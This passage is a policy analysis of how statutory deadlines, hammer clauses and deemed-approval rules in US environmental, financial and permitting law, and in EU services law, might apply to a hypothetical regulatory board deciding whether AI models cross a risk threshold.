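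Under an ordinary deadline, the developer's position is uncertain from day 61. If it was free to use the model during the review, it may continue, but the regulator could still issue a valid finding against the model at any time. A company deciding whether to build products on the model would have to plan for that. The developer could sue for a decision; a later section discusses the separate matter of challenging the silence itself.

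### How often agencies miss deadlines

Atherley's *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, published in 2015 by the R Street Institute, a think tank, found that agencies had missed more than 1,400 deadlines. Atherley searched the Unified Agenda, the government's regular list of rules in progress, and found about 4,320 statutory deadlines set between 1995 and 2014. Only 2,684 had enough information to show whether the agency was on time, and agencies met 47.4% of those.

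The number is approximate, and the study's conclusion gives it as "nearly 1,300" without explaining the difference. Agencies reported the due dates themselves. Atherley also resolved doubtful cases in the agencies' favor, for example by counting temporary rules as final ones, which would raise the success rate. Nobody knows how agencies did on the roughly 1,600 deadlines without usable data.

Other counts are worse. In the data behind *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, which cover 1988 to 2003, agencies met only 27% of deadlines. Government auditors found that the EPA was late on 256 of the 338 Clean Air Act actions they checked. Using Gersen and O'Connell's data, Wu reports that agencies finished an average of 386 days after the deadline, or 508 days for significant actions.

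Agencies miss deadlines partly because they are slow and partly because Congress sets some that they have little chance of meeting. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms called for more than 400 rules within a year, according to Wu, and agencies had written only 224 by May 2023. Congress also gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three years to process a licence application for the Yucca Mountain waste site, then repeatedly failed to fund the work. Some misses may even be healthy. ACUS's *Time Limits on Agency Actions* (1978), a report for the federal body that studies agency procedure, argues that a deadline staff nearly always meet is too loose to be useful to managers.

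Atherley's data also include deadlines closer to the board's than those for general rules. These apply each time a certain kind of case arrives, such as a petition to protect a species. Atherley grouped them with deadlines for periodic reviews, and agencies met 50.6% of the combined group, compared with 46% of deadlines in one-off orders from Congress to make a rule. The group is mixed, but it gives little reason to think that agencies are much more punctual with recurring work.

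Statutory deadlines, which applied to about 8% of the rulemakings that Gersen and O'Connell studied, speed up rulemaking modestly. The Congressional Research Service puts the average time saved at around 100 days, while the average rulemaking took 511 days. But agencies facing deadlines are more likely to issue interim final rules, which take effect without the usual public comment beforehand, and they move staff away from work that has no deadline. An AI board might likewise rush its 60-day reviews and neglect to recheck models already in use.

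### One delay suit from start to finish

A dispute over hexavalent chromium, a hazardous industrial chemical, shows how long the court route can take. In July 1993, a workers' union and the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) for an emergency limit on workers' exposure. OSHA refused the emergency limit but agreed to start work on a rule.

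Little happened, and the petitioners sued in 1997 and lost. Public Citizen sued again in 2002 with another union, and this time the court ordered OSHA to proceed. It gave the two sides 60 days to agree on a timetable, as long as the hypothetical board would have for its whole decision. They settled late that year. OSHA met both agreed dates, proposing the rule by October 2004 and finishing it by late February 2006.

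The whole process took more than twelve and a half years, including more than three years after the successful suit. By comparison, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Fable 5 by mid-June, about four months later. At that pace, a company could release nine more models between OSHA's settlement and its final rule.

An AI case should be quicker than the chromium dispute. That dispute began with a petition, not a missed statutory deadline, so the petitioners had a weaker claim than the board's challengers would have. Setting a workplace standard for many industries is also a much bigger job than making a finding about one model, and a judge could reasonably give the board a few weeks. But the challenger would first have to file the suit, wait for the government's response and perhaps go through an appeal, so even a fast case could outlast a four-month release cycle.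 Challengers may also be slow to sue. Mastrodimos describes an environmental group that sued the EPA six years after a statutory deadline had passed.

Court-ordered deadlines seem to work better than statutory ones. Atherley found that agencies met nearly 80% of just under 600 judicial deadlines. More than 500 of these applied to the Interior Department and the EPA, which constantly deal with lawsuits over missed deadlines, so a new AI board might not do as well.

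### Why leave it to a judge?

The main argument for relying on courts is that a judge can ask why the decision is late. The FDA admitted in *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991) that it had repeatedly missed a 180-day deadline for generic drug applications. The D.C. Circuit refused to order a faster decision for Barr because the agency was behind on generic applications in general. An order would have moved Barr to the "head of the queue" and everyone else back one place.

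An AI board with several overlapping reviews could face the same problem. If one developer won a court order, the board might have to delay its review of a more dangerous model to decide that developer's case. A judge can take this into account. A judge can also give three more weeks to a board that is waiting for test logs and refuse them to a board that has had the logs all along, while a fixed default would treat both boards the same.

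Wu argues that penalties for lateness work best when Congress expects an agency to avoid its duty and the agency has enough resources to comply. An understaffed agency may meet the deadline only by neglecting other work. Wu would instead reward punctual agencies with lighter court review, which seems risky for a finding that could restrict a company's main product. Sylvester wants courts to enforce statutory deadlines strictly and prefers this to hammer clauses, the automatic alternative discussed in the next section.

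However, only some courts give judges this flexibility. Under the Tenth Circuit's approach, a judge cannot excuse a missed statutory deadline for any reason and can adjust only the new date. Where the TRAC factors apply, judges tend to defer to the agency's account of its priorities, so they may not examine its reasons closely. The results are also hard to predict. One critic quoted by the Congressional Research Service says courts can use the factors to support "virtually any conclusion they want to reach".

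The more serious difficulty is that a developer that was free to use the model during the review can keep using it while the judge weighs the reasons for the delay, such as the board's workload, and then until the board acts. Weighing those reasons would not reduce the risk from the model during those months.

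## How did the hazardous-waste hammers work, and have later hammers worked?

A hammer clause sets a consequence that takes effect on the day an agency misses its deadline, without waiting for a judge. Congress wrote a series of these clauses for hazardous waste in 1984, after the first rules had come out years late despite an ordinary deadline and then a court order.

### Why Congress stopped trusting the EPA

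The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 gave the EPA 18 months to write rules covering hazardous waste from the factory to its final disposal. In *An Overview of RCRA* (1991), Hill, a lawyer at the agency, says the Carter administration made funding for the work a low priority, and the agency missed the date. Citizens sued, and the EPA issued the rules in three stages under a court order. The last stage came in July 1982, more than four years late.

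By then the Reagan administration had taken office with plans to cut regulation. The EPA delayed further rules and failed to set up adequate enforcement, and a scandal broke out over alleged mismanagement and political favouritism among its top officials. Small businesses were another grievance, because in 1980 the agency had exempted anyone producing less than 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month. It lacked the resources to regulate everybody, but it had promised to bring in those above 100 kilograms within two to five years, and by 1984 it still hadn't. Rosbe and Gulley (1984), in *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, describe members of Congress as frustrated by both the missing rules and the loopholes in the finished ones.

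President Reagan signed the amendments on 8 November 1984. They gave the EPA more than 50 deadlines and over 30 rules to write, and Congress settled many technical details that it would normally have left to the agency. Rosbe and Gulley, lawyers in private practice, thought it might be unrealistic to expect the EPA to finish. Wu later argued that penalties for lateness suit an agency that has the resources to perform its duty but avoids it. In 1984 Congress had good evidence that the EPA was avoiding its duty, but much less that it had the resources to perform it.

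### A mild hammer for small businesses

Congress told the EPA to write standards by 31 March 1986 for businesses producing between 100 and 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month, such as dry cleaners and petrol stations. If the agency missed that date, those businesses would have to follow a short set of rules written by Congress until the EPA issued its own. They would have to send a tracking form with each shipment, use only sites with a federal permit or temporary permission to operate, report problems with the forms, and keep copies for up to three years.

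The first version of the House bill would have applied every rule for large producers to small ones. Environmental and industry groups then negotiated the milder version, and a House amendment adopted their text word for word. Rosbe and Gulley put the cost of regulating the more than 130,000 small producers at up to $100 million a year, or about $770 each.

If EPA had missed its deadline, therefore, no one would have been shut down. Congress could write a workable fallback partly because EPA already had rules for large producers that Congress could copy and simplify.

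### The bans on land disposal

The hammers for land disposal were much harsher. "Land disposal" covers landfills, waste ponds, waste piles, injection wells and similar methods. These were the cheapest and most common ways to get rid of hazardous waste, but the waste could eventually leak into groundwater. Congress wanted companies to treat or burn the waste instead.

Congress started with the wastes it considered most urgent. A ban on land disposal of solvents and certain dioxin wastes took effect after 24 months, and a ban on the "California list" followed after 32. That list covered strong acids, liquids containing PCBs (toxic industrial chemicals), and liquids with more than a stated amount of cyanide or certain metals, such as 500 milligrams of arsenic per litre. The EPA could prevent a ban only by finding that it was not needed to protect health and the environment for as long as the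 waste remained hazardous.

The EPA had to draw up a schedule ranking all its other listed wastes by danger and volume, and then deal with them in three groups, known as the thirds.

| Deadline | Wastes | If the EPA did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 1986 | Solvents and dioxins | No land disposal, except in deep injection wells |
| 8 July 1987 | California list | No land disposal, except in deep injection wells |
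| 8 August 1988 | Solvents, dioxins and California list in deep wells | No injection |
| 8 August 1988 | First third | Soft hammer |
| 8 June 1989 | Second third | Soft hammer |
| 8 May 1990 | Last third, and anything left over from the first two | Hard hammer: no land disposal |

Under the soft hammer, a company could still put the waste in a landfill or pond only on two conditions. First, the site had to meet the standards for new facilities, which generally meant groundwater monitoring and two liners with a system between them to collect contaminated liquid. A landfill also needed a collection system above the liners. Second, the company had to certify to the EPA that it had looked for treatment capacity and that this site was "the only practical alternative to treatment" available to it at the time. These conditions applied until the EPA acted on that waste.

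The clause for the hard hammer had no such ending. Congress wrote only that the waste "shall be prohibited from land disposal". Rosbe and Gulley read this to mean that the EPA would lose its power to permit any land disposal of a waste once the final deadline passed, and they called the result irrational. Officials do not seem to have shared that reading, because the EPA issued replacement standards for some of these wastes in 1993. But the drafting matters for an AI law, because a developer could spend months in court over the difference between "restricted until the board decides" and "restricted if the board has not decided by day 60".

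### One waste under both hammers

Suppose a factory produced a sludge that the EPA had placed in the first third, and the agency had no treatment standard ready for it by 8 August 1988. The factory had been able to send the sludge to a hazardous-waste landfill, but from that day the landfill had to meet the newer standards, and the factory had to certify that it had no practical way to treat the sludge. It could not truthfully certify this if a nearby incinerator had room at a reasonable price.

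The June 1989 deadline for the second third changed nothing for this sludge. The factory could keep using the landfill under the same conditions for a total of 21 months.

The hard hammer was due on 8 May 1990. If the EPA had still set no standard by then, the factory could not have put the sludge in a landfill even after burning it to ash. Hill explains that whatever remains after treating a listed waste is normally still a listed waste, and there would have been no treatment standard for the ash to meet.

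That did not happen. In *Land Disposal Restrictions for Third Third Scheduled Wastes* (1990), the EPA set standards for the last third and for wastes still under the soft hammer. Unless the sludge qualified for a longer delay, the factory had until 8 August 1990 to start treating it. In the meantime, any landfill that took it untreated had to meet the newer standards.

### The safety valves

A ban would have been unworkable if the country had too few incinerators and treatment plants, so Congress provided three ways to delay or avoid it.

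- **Capacity variance.** The EPA could delay a ban on a particular waste nationwide for up to two years, until enough safe alternative capacity was available.
- **Case-by-case extension.** A single applicant could get up to one more year, renewable once, if it had a binding contract to provide new capacity but could not have it ready in time for reasons outside its control.
- **No-migration petition.** A company could keep using a disposal site if it showed "to a reasonable degree of certainty" that nothing hazardous would escape while the waste remained hazardous.

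A variance and an extension granted twice could together delay a ban by four years. During that time, any landfill or pond taking the waste had to meet the standards for new facilities. Proving that nothing would migrate was much harder, and Rosbe and Gulley thought it was nearly impossible.

None of these provisions was meant to give the EPA more time to decide. In 1990, though, the agency gave a three-month variance to every waste in the rule that did not get a longer one. It explained that treatment capacity was not immediately available even where the data showed there was enough. That was probably true, but the variance also gave companies time to read a 200-page rule that took effect on 8 May and did not appear in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, until 1 June. The EPA also had some control over which deadline applied. For example, it moved mixed radioactive waste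 to the last third.

Congress prohibited companies from storing a banned waste, except to build up enough for proper treatment or disposal. Otherwise, a factory could have avoided the bans by filling a warehouse with drums and waiting for the EPA to act. An AI law that blocked a model's release but not its internal use would leave a similar gap.

### What the EPA finished and what it put off

The EPA met all three deadlines for the thirds, at least formally. J. J. Keller's *Purpose and scope*, a compliance publisher's copy of a federal table, gives the effective dates of the three rules as 8 August 1988, 8 June 1989 and 8 May 1990, which are the statutory dates. The EPA (1990) announced on 8 May 1990 that it had issued the last of five scheduled rules.

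The first two rules were incomplete. In *Land Disposal Restrictions for Second Third Scheduled Wastes*, the EPA set standards for some wastes and put others under the soft hammer. Wastes from the first third also still lacked standards in 1990. The agency let the soft hammer take effect when the consequence was tolerable, and finished the remaining work when the next consequence was a total ban. Harsher defaults may get more work done, or the EPA may just have needed the extra months.

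The EPA rushed the final rule. Its *Background document response to comments on the Third Third land-disposal restrictions* dates the proposal to 22 November 1989, less than six months before the hard hammer. In that time the agency had to take comments, revise standards for a long list of wastes, and finish the text. In January 1991 it corrected errors in the rule in a notice, *Land Disposal Restrictions for Third Third Scheduled Wastes* (1991).

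A more serious problem was how the rule handled dilution. Wastes that are hazardous because they catch fire, corrode or react violently may also contain toxic chemicals. Adding water can stop a liquid from being corrosive without removing those chemicals. In its proposal the EPA had argued against diluting ignitable wastes, partly because doing so could release dangerous vapours, but in the final rule it accepted dilution for most ignitable, corrosive and reactive wastes.

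The agency admitted that this did not fully deal with the toxic chemicals. It called the problem "too difficult to resolve in this proceeding", citing the "extraordinary pressures and limited review time" of the May deadline. Needleman (1994) says in *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* that time constraints and the hammers led the EPA to ignore the issue indefinitely.

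Companies, trade associations and environmental groups filed fourteen petitions against the rule. In *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1992), the D.C. Circuit accepted the EPA's broadest claim, that it could require treatment even after a waste had stopped being ignitable or corrosive. But the judges struck down the dilution standard for ignitable and corrosive wastes. For reactive wastes, they said the EPA must limit dilution to safe methods or show that there was no significant risk of a violent reaction. They also sent back the standards for lead and chromium because the agency's data did not seem to support them. They wrote that the EPA's admissions about toxic chemicals could not substitute for a rule that followed the statute.

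In May 1993, three years after meeting its deadline, the EPA issued new standards for some of the ignitable and corrosive wastes, this time with limits on the toxic chemicals. An August settlement with the environmental groups set dates for more rules. Congress later took part of the dispute away from the court. The current U.S. Code exempts many wastes that lose their hazardous characteristic in water-treatment systems or before injection into certain deep wells, two of the disputed practices.

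### Did the hammers work?

The hazardous-waste hammers succeeded in getting rules out on time. The EPA had finished its first hazardous-waste rules more than four years late, and it was late on most of the Clean Air Act actions that auditors checked. Under the hammers, it produced three large, technical rules with effective dates that matched the statute to the day. The hammers were not the only change, since Congress had also made many decisions for the EPA in advance, but the threat of a total ban very likely made a difference.

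Congress also set a deadline in the same statute without a hammer. When the EPA listed a new hazardous waste after November 1984, it had six months to decide about land disposal. Environmentalists sued in 1989. In *Land Disposal Restrictions for Newly Listed Wastes and Hazardous Debris*, the EPA says it set standards for certain of these wastes under a proposed settlement that gave it until June 1992. Without a hammer, the same office seems to have gone back to missing deadlines and settling lawsuits.

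This comparison also supports the main complaint about hammers, that they take staff away from other work. The newly listed wastes may have waited because the EPA was busy with the wastes that had hammers. If every deadline had carried a hammer, the agency might have missed more of them. Hill wrote in 1991 that the waste programme had come to focus "almost exclusively" on the 1984 requirements. Congress partly wanted that, but it left little room to address a danger that nobody had anticipated in 1984.

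The cost complaint is harder to judge. Rosbe and Gulley cite an EPA official's estimate that up to 70 percent of about 1,500 land-disposal facilities might close, but he was predicting the effect of the stricter construction standards, which applied whether or not the agency was late. The EPA expected its rules to require treatment of seven million tons of waste once they were fully in force. Most of the expense came from the policy of treating waste before burying it, which the EPA would also have imposed if it had acted on time without any hammer. The hammers added the risk of a total ban, which the safety valves and the 1990 rule largely averted.

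The evidence on weak standards is stronger, since the EPA itself said it left out the toxic chemicals because of the deadline. Still, time pressure does not explain every mistake. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *American Petroleum Inst. v. EPA* (1990), the court ruled that the agency had unlawfully exempted a zinc-bearing waste. The EPA made that error in the rule for the first third, when only the soft hammer was close. It might also have allowed dilution even with another year, because it believed that removing the hazardous property was enough for most of these wastes.

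As with the 1990 rule, an AI board could meet its day-60 deadline by issuing a finding that left out the hardest question, such as whether to count the attempts in which a model cheated. A court might then take two years to send the finding back.

### Mortgages and debit cards

Congress has used hammers only occasionally since 1984, including for food labels and toxic air pollution. In *Statutory Hammers*, a March 2026 essay in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, Lipton argues that Congress should use them much more often. Lipton, who works at the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, names artificial intelligence as one of the fields where lawmakers will be tempted to leave hard choices to an agency. He is more concerned about lawsuits that stop agencies' rules from taking effect than about slow agencies.

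Suppose a new rule would cost a company $5 million a year. If the law has no hammer and the company gets a court to strike the rule down, it saves the $5 million. But if the law imposes a default that would cost the company $10 million a year when no rule is in force, winning in court would leave it $5 million a year worse off. According to Lipton, this gives companies a reason to provide the agency with good data well before any lawsuit, because they need it to write a rule milder than the default. He thinks hammers also affect judges, because without one, a judge who strikes down a rule can appear simply to be preserving the status quo.

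His two main cases come from the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that followed the financial crisis. For mortgages, Congress wrote strict standards into the statute, including a duty to assess whether borrowers could repay. Many of these would take effect automatically if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did not issue rules within 18 months of opening. Any rules it issued had to take effect within a year, so the agency could not delay them indefinitely.

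The mortgage industry responded with extensive data and arguments. Lenders warned, for example, that the proposed treatment of fees would make small loans more expensive or harder to get. The bureau refused to exempt those loans but adjusted the limits for them. Lipton reports that no lawsuits followed. When a later case threatened the bureau's existence, mortgage groups told the Supreme Court that undoing the rules would have "catastrophic consequences".

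For debit cards, Congress told the Federal Reserve to limit the fee that merchants pay on each purchase to an amount "reasonable and proportional" to the cost, but set no default cap. The Fed proposed a cap of 12 cents and in 2011 adopted 21 cents plus 0.05 percent of the purchase. Lipton suggests it may have raised the cap because it feared a lawsuit from the banks. Merchants sued for a lower cap and lost in 2014. A second group of plaintiffs, including Corner Post, later filed a similar case in North Dakota. The Supreme Court let it proceed in 2024, and the district court then struck down the rule nationwide. An appeal was pending when Lipton wrote. He argues that a default cap of 10 cents in the statute would have kept some limit in place whatever the courts decided.

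### Does a hammer really discourage lawsuits?

The comparison is better than most because both provisions came from the same law. However, the debit-card case does not fit the argument very well. Lipton argues that industry sues because it has nothing to lose, which was true of the banks. But by his own account, merchants brought the first case, even though they risked losing the only cap they had.

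With a 10-cent default, the merchants would have had even more reason to sue, because defeating the Fed's 21-cent rule would have given them the lower cap they wanted. A hammer discourages lawsuits only by people who would be worse off under the default, and it gives anyone who prefers the default to the rule a reason to sue.

Lipton's account of the stakes is also inconsistent. He says the Fed's cap ended up so far above any fee in the market that it was essentially meaningless, but also that overturning it would return the market to "much higher" fees. If the cap was above every fee, removing it should have changed very little.

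The two cases differ in other ways. Merchants pay debit-card fees and banks receive them, so any fee level disappoints one side. Mortgage lenders were not fighting another large industry over a single price, and they benefited from clear rules about which loans were safe to make. The mortgage provisions were also more detailed, which left less to dispute. Two cases are too few to show how much of the difference came from the hammer.

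Industry groups challenged the 1990 hazardous-waste rule even though the fallback was a total ban on land disposal. They sought to narrow the rule rather than overturn it, arguing that the EPA lost its authority once a waste stopped being hazardous. If the court had agreed, the land ban would have covered less waste too. So a hammer may discourage attacks on a whole rule while leaving companies free to challenge parts of it or the scope of the hammer itself.

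The events after the ruling fit Lipton's argument better. Needleman explains that if the court had vacated, or cancelled, part of the rule, the hammer would have banned the disposal methods covered by that part until the EPA amended it. If the court had only sent that part back for more work, companies could have kept using those methods. At the request of industry groups, the court delayed the effect of its decision until 5 January 1993. The EPA then read the ruling as vacating very little, while the environmental groups claimed that it had vacated much more and that the ban was already in force. The August settlement ended that dispute. The hammer made a gap in the rules risky for industry and gave the environmental groups something to bargain with, although it had not prevented the lawsuits.

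Lipton's example of credit-card late fees suggests that a hammer also loses its force once an agency has issued a weak rule, because companies can fall back on that rule if they defeat a stronger one. A 2009 law required late fees to be reasonable and set criteria for judging them, a standard Lipton regards as a kind of hammer. In 2010 the Fed added a safe level of $25 for a first late payment, and card companies adopted it. When the CFPB tried to cut the safe level to $8 in 2024, a Texas court blocked the change, which left the companies with the lenient rule rather than the strict statutory standard. Lipton advises agencies to repeal the old rule first and let the statutory standard return before writing a new one.

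### Known wastes and unknown models

Each of these hammers took effect in place of a general rule that the EPA had not issued. Congress or the EPA had already decided which wastes were hazardous, in some cases specifying the concentration, such as milligrams of arsenic per litre. Once the deadline passed, applying the ban to a particular drum of sludge required knowing only what was in it. The ban could still be too broad, since some sites might have held the waste safely, but it would not have treated a harmless material as hazardous merely because the EPA was late.

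An AI threshold determination is a finding about one system, and the dispute is over whether that system belongs in the restricted class. A hammer that took effect on day 61 would restrict models because their developers had said they might be close to the threshold, and some of those models would be below it. The 1984 approach is better suited to the general rules that an AI law needs, such as the FRONTIER Act's missing rules on licensing verifiers. Congress could write basic qualifications for verifiers that would apply until the Under Secretary produced better ones.

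The six-month decision on each newly listed waste is the part of the 1984 law most like the board's job, because the EPA had to make it again each time it listed one. Congress gave that decision no hammer, so the EPA's punctuality with the thirds is weak evidence of how a hammer would work when a new model arrives every few months.

The incentive to cooperate would change too. Mortgage lenders supplied data because the bureau could give them something between the strict default and no rule. A board that can only say yes or no can't offer a middle option. A developer confident that its model was below the threshold would hand over its test logs quickly to avoid the restriction. A developer that expected an adverse finding would gain nothing by helping, since a missed deadline would also restrict the model.

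If Lipton's argument about lawsuits applied to AI, the result would also be harsher than it was for hazardous waste. Suppose the board found on day 59 that a model had crossed the threshold, and a court cancelled the finding because the developer showed that it had no evidence behind it. The board would then have made no valid decision by day 60, and a hammer written like the one of 1990 would restrict the model again. Hazardous-waste companies returned to a ban on materials that everyone agreed were dangerous, whereas the AI developer would be restricted again just after showing that the board had no evidence for its finding.

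## How does deemed approval work, and why did drug and chemical law give it up?

Under deemed approval, the reverse of a hammer provision, the applicant gets the permit if the regulator misses its deadline. Lawmakers use it mainly for building and telecommunications permits, and California strengthened its version in 2025. US drug and chemical laws once similarly let a company sell or make a new product if the regulator did not respond. Congress ended that for drugs in 1962 and for chemicals in 2016.

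### The case for letting silence count

Supporters of deemed approval first point to the harm that delay does to applicants. Neenan (2026), in *ISPs, Cities Still Miles Apart on Permitting*, quotes NTCA, a broadband trade group, which says that 30 more days can force a company to reschedule construction and bring its crews back, and may make it miss the building season altogether. Housing developers can face bills as well as delay. Elmendorf and Duncheon (2022), in *When Super-Statutes Collide*, write that a California city can make them pay for "round after round of expensive environmental studies".

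Supporters also object that silence lets an agency refuse without giving reasons. A city that rejects a project has to explain why, and the developer can challenge the explanation in court, but a judge has very little to review if the city keeps asking for more information instead.

San Francisco did something like this in October 2021. A developer wanted to build nearly 500 homes on a downtown parking lot at 469 Stevenson Street. State law makes it hard for a city to refuse housing that meets its standards, and the planning commission had found that this project did. The Board of Supervisors voted for further environmental study instead of refusing the project. One supervisor, however, said the problem was that the developer had not "negotiated a deal" with a local nonprofit. Elmendorf and Duncheon call this kind of vote a laundered denial. They are not neutral, since Elmendorf has advised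 a state legislator on changing the law, but the supervisor's remark supports their reading.

Automatic approval after a missed deadline shifts the burden from the developer to the city. The developer would otherwise have to sue and persuade a judge that the delay is unlawful. Now the city has to find the staff to decide in time, or at least find a reason to say no. Supporters can fairly add that the city keeps its power to refuse, because it can still reject the project on the last day.

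The argument for deemed approval is strongest when the agency could have decided but chose not to. It is weaker when the agency cannot tell whether the model crossed the threshold, for example because a board has three incompatible measurements of it. Such a board could avoid a default approval only by making a decision based on evidence it didn't trust.

### A California permit, step by step

California's 1977 Permit Streamlining Act covers decisions on individual permits but not "legislative" decisions such as zoning changes (Bronowski, 1991).

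Suppose a developer applies on 1 March to build 40 flats. The city has 30 calendar days to say in writing whether the application is complete. It can ask only for items on a checklist it has already published. If it says nothing by 31 March, the law treats the application as complete. If it lists missing items, it cannot add new ones when the developer resubmits. The developer can appeal against a finding that the application is incomplete, and if the city doesn't decide the appeal within 60 days, the application also counts as complete. These rules are in *Portions of the Permit Streamlining Act* (2026), a fact sheet from the state housing department (HCD).

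For most projects, the time limit for deciding on a permit starts only after the city has complied with the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), not when the application is complete. CEQA may require a long report on the project's environmental effects. Counsel Stack's *California § 65950* gives the current time limits.

| What starts the clock | Days to decide |
|---|---|
| City certifies a full environmental report | 180 |
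| City certifies a full report on a housing project | 90 |
| The same, if at least 49% of the homes are affordable and certain funding conditions apply | 60 |
| City adopts a shorter "negative declaration" instead of a full report | 60 |
| City finds the project exempt from environmental review | 60 |
| City receives a complete application that it only has to check against fixed rules | 60 |
| City finishes certain earlier steps, for projects under one newer exemption | 30 |

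Suppose the city finds on 1 May that the flats are exempt under the ordinary rules. It then has until 30 June to approve or reject them, unless it and the developer agree in writing to extend the deadline. If it misses the deadline, its failure to act "shall be deemed approval of the permit application", in the words of FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*. A city that lacks information has one lawful way to avoid this, because an inadequate application can be a ground for refusal.

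Until 2025, the developer got the permit only if the public had also received any notice the law required. If the city had not given notice, the developer could, but *Reducing Red Tape*, by the law firm Cox Castle, describes that route as "uncertain and cumbersome, and thus rarely used". Once the developer had given notice, the city had a final 60 days to act, according to Huckelbridge (2025) in *AB 130 and Coastal Commission Appeals When Projects Are Deemed Approved*. If the developer of the flats had given notice on 1 July, the city could still have refused until 30 August.

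A law known as AB 130 removed that step on 30 June 2025, so approval now follows automatically when the first deadline passes. The city must still notify the public and hold any required hearing, and a developer can sue to make it do so, but the statute no longer makes notice a condition of approval.

That helps the developer but can hurt the neighbours, who may lose the hearing where they could object because the city was slow. In a case filed at the Santa Barbara Superior Court in February 2025, challengers argue that an approval by silence is invalid if the city never gave the notice that the constitution requires. Courts had already disagreed about what notice the old rule required. Perkins Coie's *Public Notice Need Not State Permit Will Be Deemed Approved* reports a decision that the notice didn't have to warn people about approval by silence, although an earlier court had said that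 it did. The applicants in that case had remodelled before applying for permits, and they did not have to undo the work because the state's Coastal Commission had been slow.

Even after an automatic approval, the applicant may not be able to start building. The California Legislature's analysis of a 2025 bill notes that the applicant may have to sue the local government to get the permit. Near the coast, opponents may be able to appeal to the Coastal Commission, and Huckelbridge points out that the Act's deadlines don't apply to those appeals.

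The two sides may also disagree about whether the deadline has passed. The developer of a 23-storey tower in San Diego claims automatic approval and says the city must issue building permits immediately. According to the Times of San Diego, the city replies that the plans were "incomplete or incorrect" and that the developer changed them with each submission. KGTV's *Opponents claim small win as Pacific Beach high-rise faces new delay* reports that the city has declined to move the project forward because of "several significant outstanding issues". An AI developer could likewise claim approval on day 61 while the board insisted that missing test logs had paused the review period.

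### When the clock starts

The original 1977 Act was much stricter on paper. A city had one year to decide after receiving a complete application, and environmental review had its own one-year limit. Elmendorf and Duncheon argue that the legislature meant the two periods to run at the same time. Part of their evidence is that the Act allowed extra time for federal environmental reviews but not for state ones.

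In 1990, however, a California appeals court called automatic approval before the end of environmental review too "drastic", and it started the one-year clock only once the review was complete. In a 2009 case, *Schellinger Brothers v. City of Sebastopol*, another court held that a developer who had cooperated with the city well past the review deadline had lost the right to enforce it. Developers have good reason to cooperate with a city that controls their permit, so hardly anyone could force the review to end and the one-year clock to start. Elmendorf and Duncheon conclude that the courts had made the clock "largely nugatory".

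Approval by silence did not help the project at 469 Stevenson Street because the supervisors sent the environmental report back, which kept the permit clock from starting. The 2025 reform helps projects that are exempt from review or that the city only checks against fixed rules. For a project that needs a full report, the clock still starts when the city certifies the report.

A city is also more likely to end up in court for doing too little environmental review than too much. Opponents can challenge a report that leaves something out, but a developer has no practical remedy against repeated unnecessary studies, so a cautious official will order the extra study.

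An AI statute could have the same weakness if its 60 days began only when the board declared a developer's evidence complete. California's 30-day rule on completeness, which requires a published checklist and bars new requests later, is a sensible protection. But it depends on the city knowing in advance which documents it will need, and a board testing a new kind of model may not know that.

### Changes to an existing phone mast

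The federal rule for wireless equipment is narrower and works more smoothly. American Action Forum's *Broadband Permitting Reform* explains that in 2012 Congress required state and local governments to approve requests to add, replace or remove transmission equipment at existing wireless sites, if the change does not substantially alter the structure's size. For most towers away from public streets, a company can increase the height by 10%, or by enough to fit one more set of antennas within about 20 feet of the nearest existing set, whichever is greater.

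The city has 60 days to act on an application, and the first 30 to say in writing what is missing. If it does so on day 20, the clock stops with 40 days left. If the company then sends the documents on day 35, the clock restarts and the deadline becomes day 75. The city has ten days after receiving the documents to say that something on its original list is still missing, but it cannot add to the list. If day 75 passes without a decision, federal rules treat the application as granted. The grant takes effect once the company tells the city in writing that the time has run out, and either side can take a dispute to court.

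The default is easier to defend here because Congress had already decided the main question. A city must approve any change that falls within the rule, so the default only grants an approval the city was already required to give. It can still be hard to tell whether a particular change falls within the rule. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) shows the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) still trying to clarify what counts as a "concealment element", a feature that disguises a mast, after a court sent the issue back.

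An AI board would not have that advantage. The whole dispute is whether the model is over the threshold, so automatic clearance would resolve it in the developer's favor even though the board had not reached a decision.

The wireless industry wants deemed approval to cover more kinds of equipment. Broadband Breakfast's *Wireless Industry Wants FCC to Cap Local Permitting Fees, Impose Shot Clocks* reports that the trade group CTIA asked the FCC to treat siting applications as granted whenever a locality misses its deadline. The FCC has been considering this alongside changes to its 60-, 90- and 150-day limits, and set 2 November 2026 as its target for new rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Agenda Targets November to Finalize Wireless Siting Rules* (2026). Most of the opposition came from cities, counties and state associations.

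### How often does silence approve anything?

Reliable counts are hard to find. The law firm Cox Castle describes the old Californian route as rarely used, but that is an impression rather than a statistic. The automatic version is too new to have much of a record.

Even if deemed approval is rarely used, the rule may still have an effect, because a city may hurry to decide on day 59 to avoid automatic approval on day 60. But deemed approval would also be rare if the clock almost never started. For larger projects in California, Elmendorf and Duncheon's history makes the second explanation more likely.

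Evidence on speed is just as thin. The industry group USTelecom told the FCC that one national internet provider got the "vast majority" of its permits within 90 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Industry, Local Governments Still Disagree Strongly on Permitting* (2026). Those permits were for fibre and other wired networks, for which the FCC was then only considering a 120-day limit. So most decisions were already fairly quick without the limit, which would mainly affect the slow minority. Neenan also reports that a lawyer for 21 cities and counties argued in reply comments to the FCC that the industry had collected few complaints for a country with so many local governments. USTelecom says the slow cases still shape where companies invest, which may be true even if they are rare.

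A study would need to compare similar permits with and without a default to show that the default speeds decisions. Neither side in the FCC dispute offered that comparison, and both had a stake in the answer.

### Silence as consent in the European Union

The EU's 2006 Services Directive makes approval by silence the general rule for the permissions that governments require from service businesses across a large part of the economy. It excludes fields such as healthcare, financial services and transport.

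Under article 13, the authority must set and publish its time limit in advance. The period begins when the applicant has submitted all the documents. If the case is complex, the authority can extthe period once, for a limited time, but it must explain the extension before the original period ends. If it doesn't answer by the deadline, article 13(4) treats the authorisation as granted.

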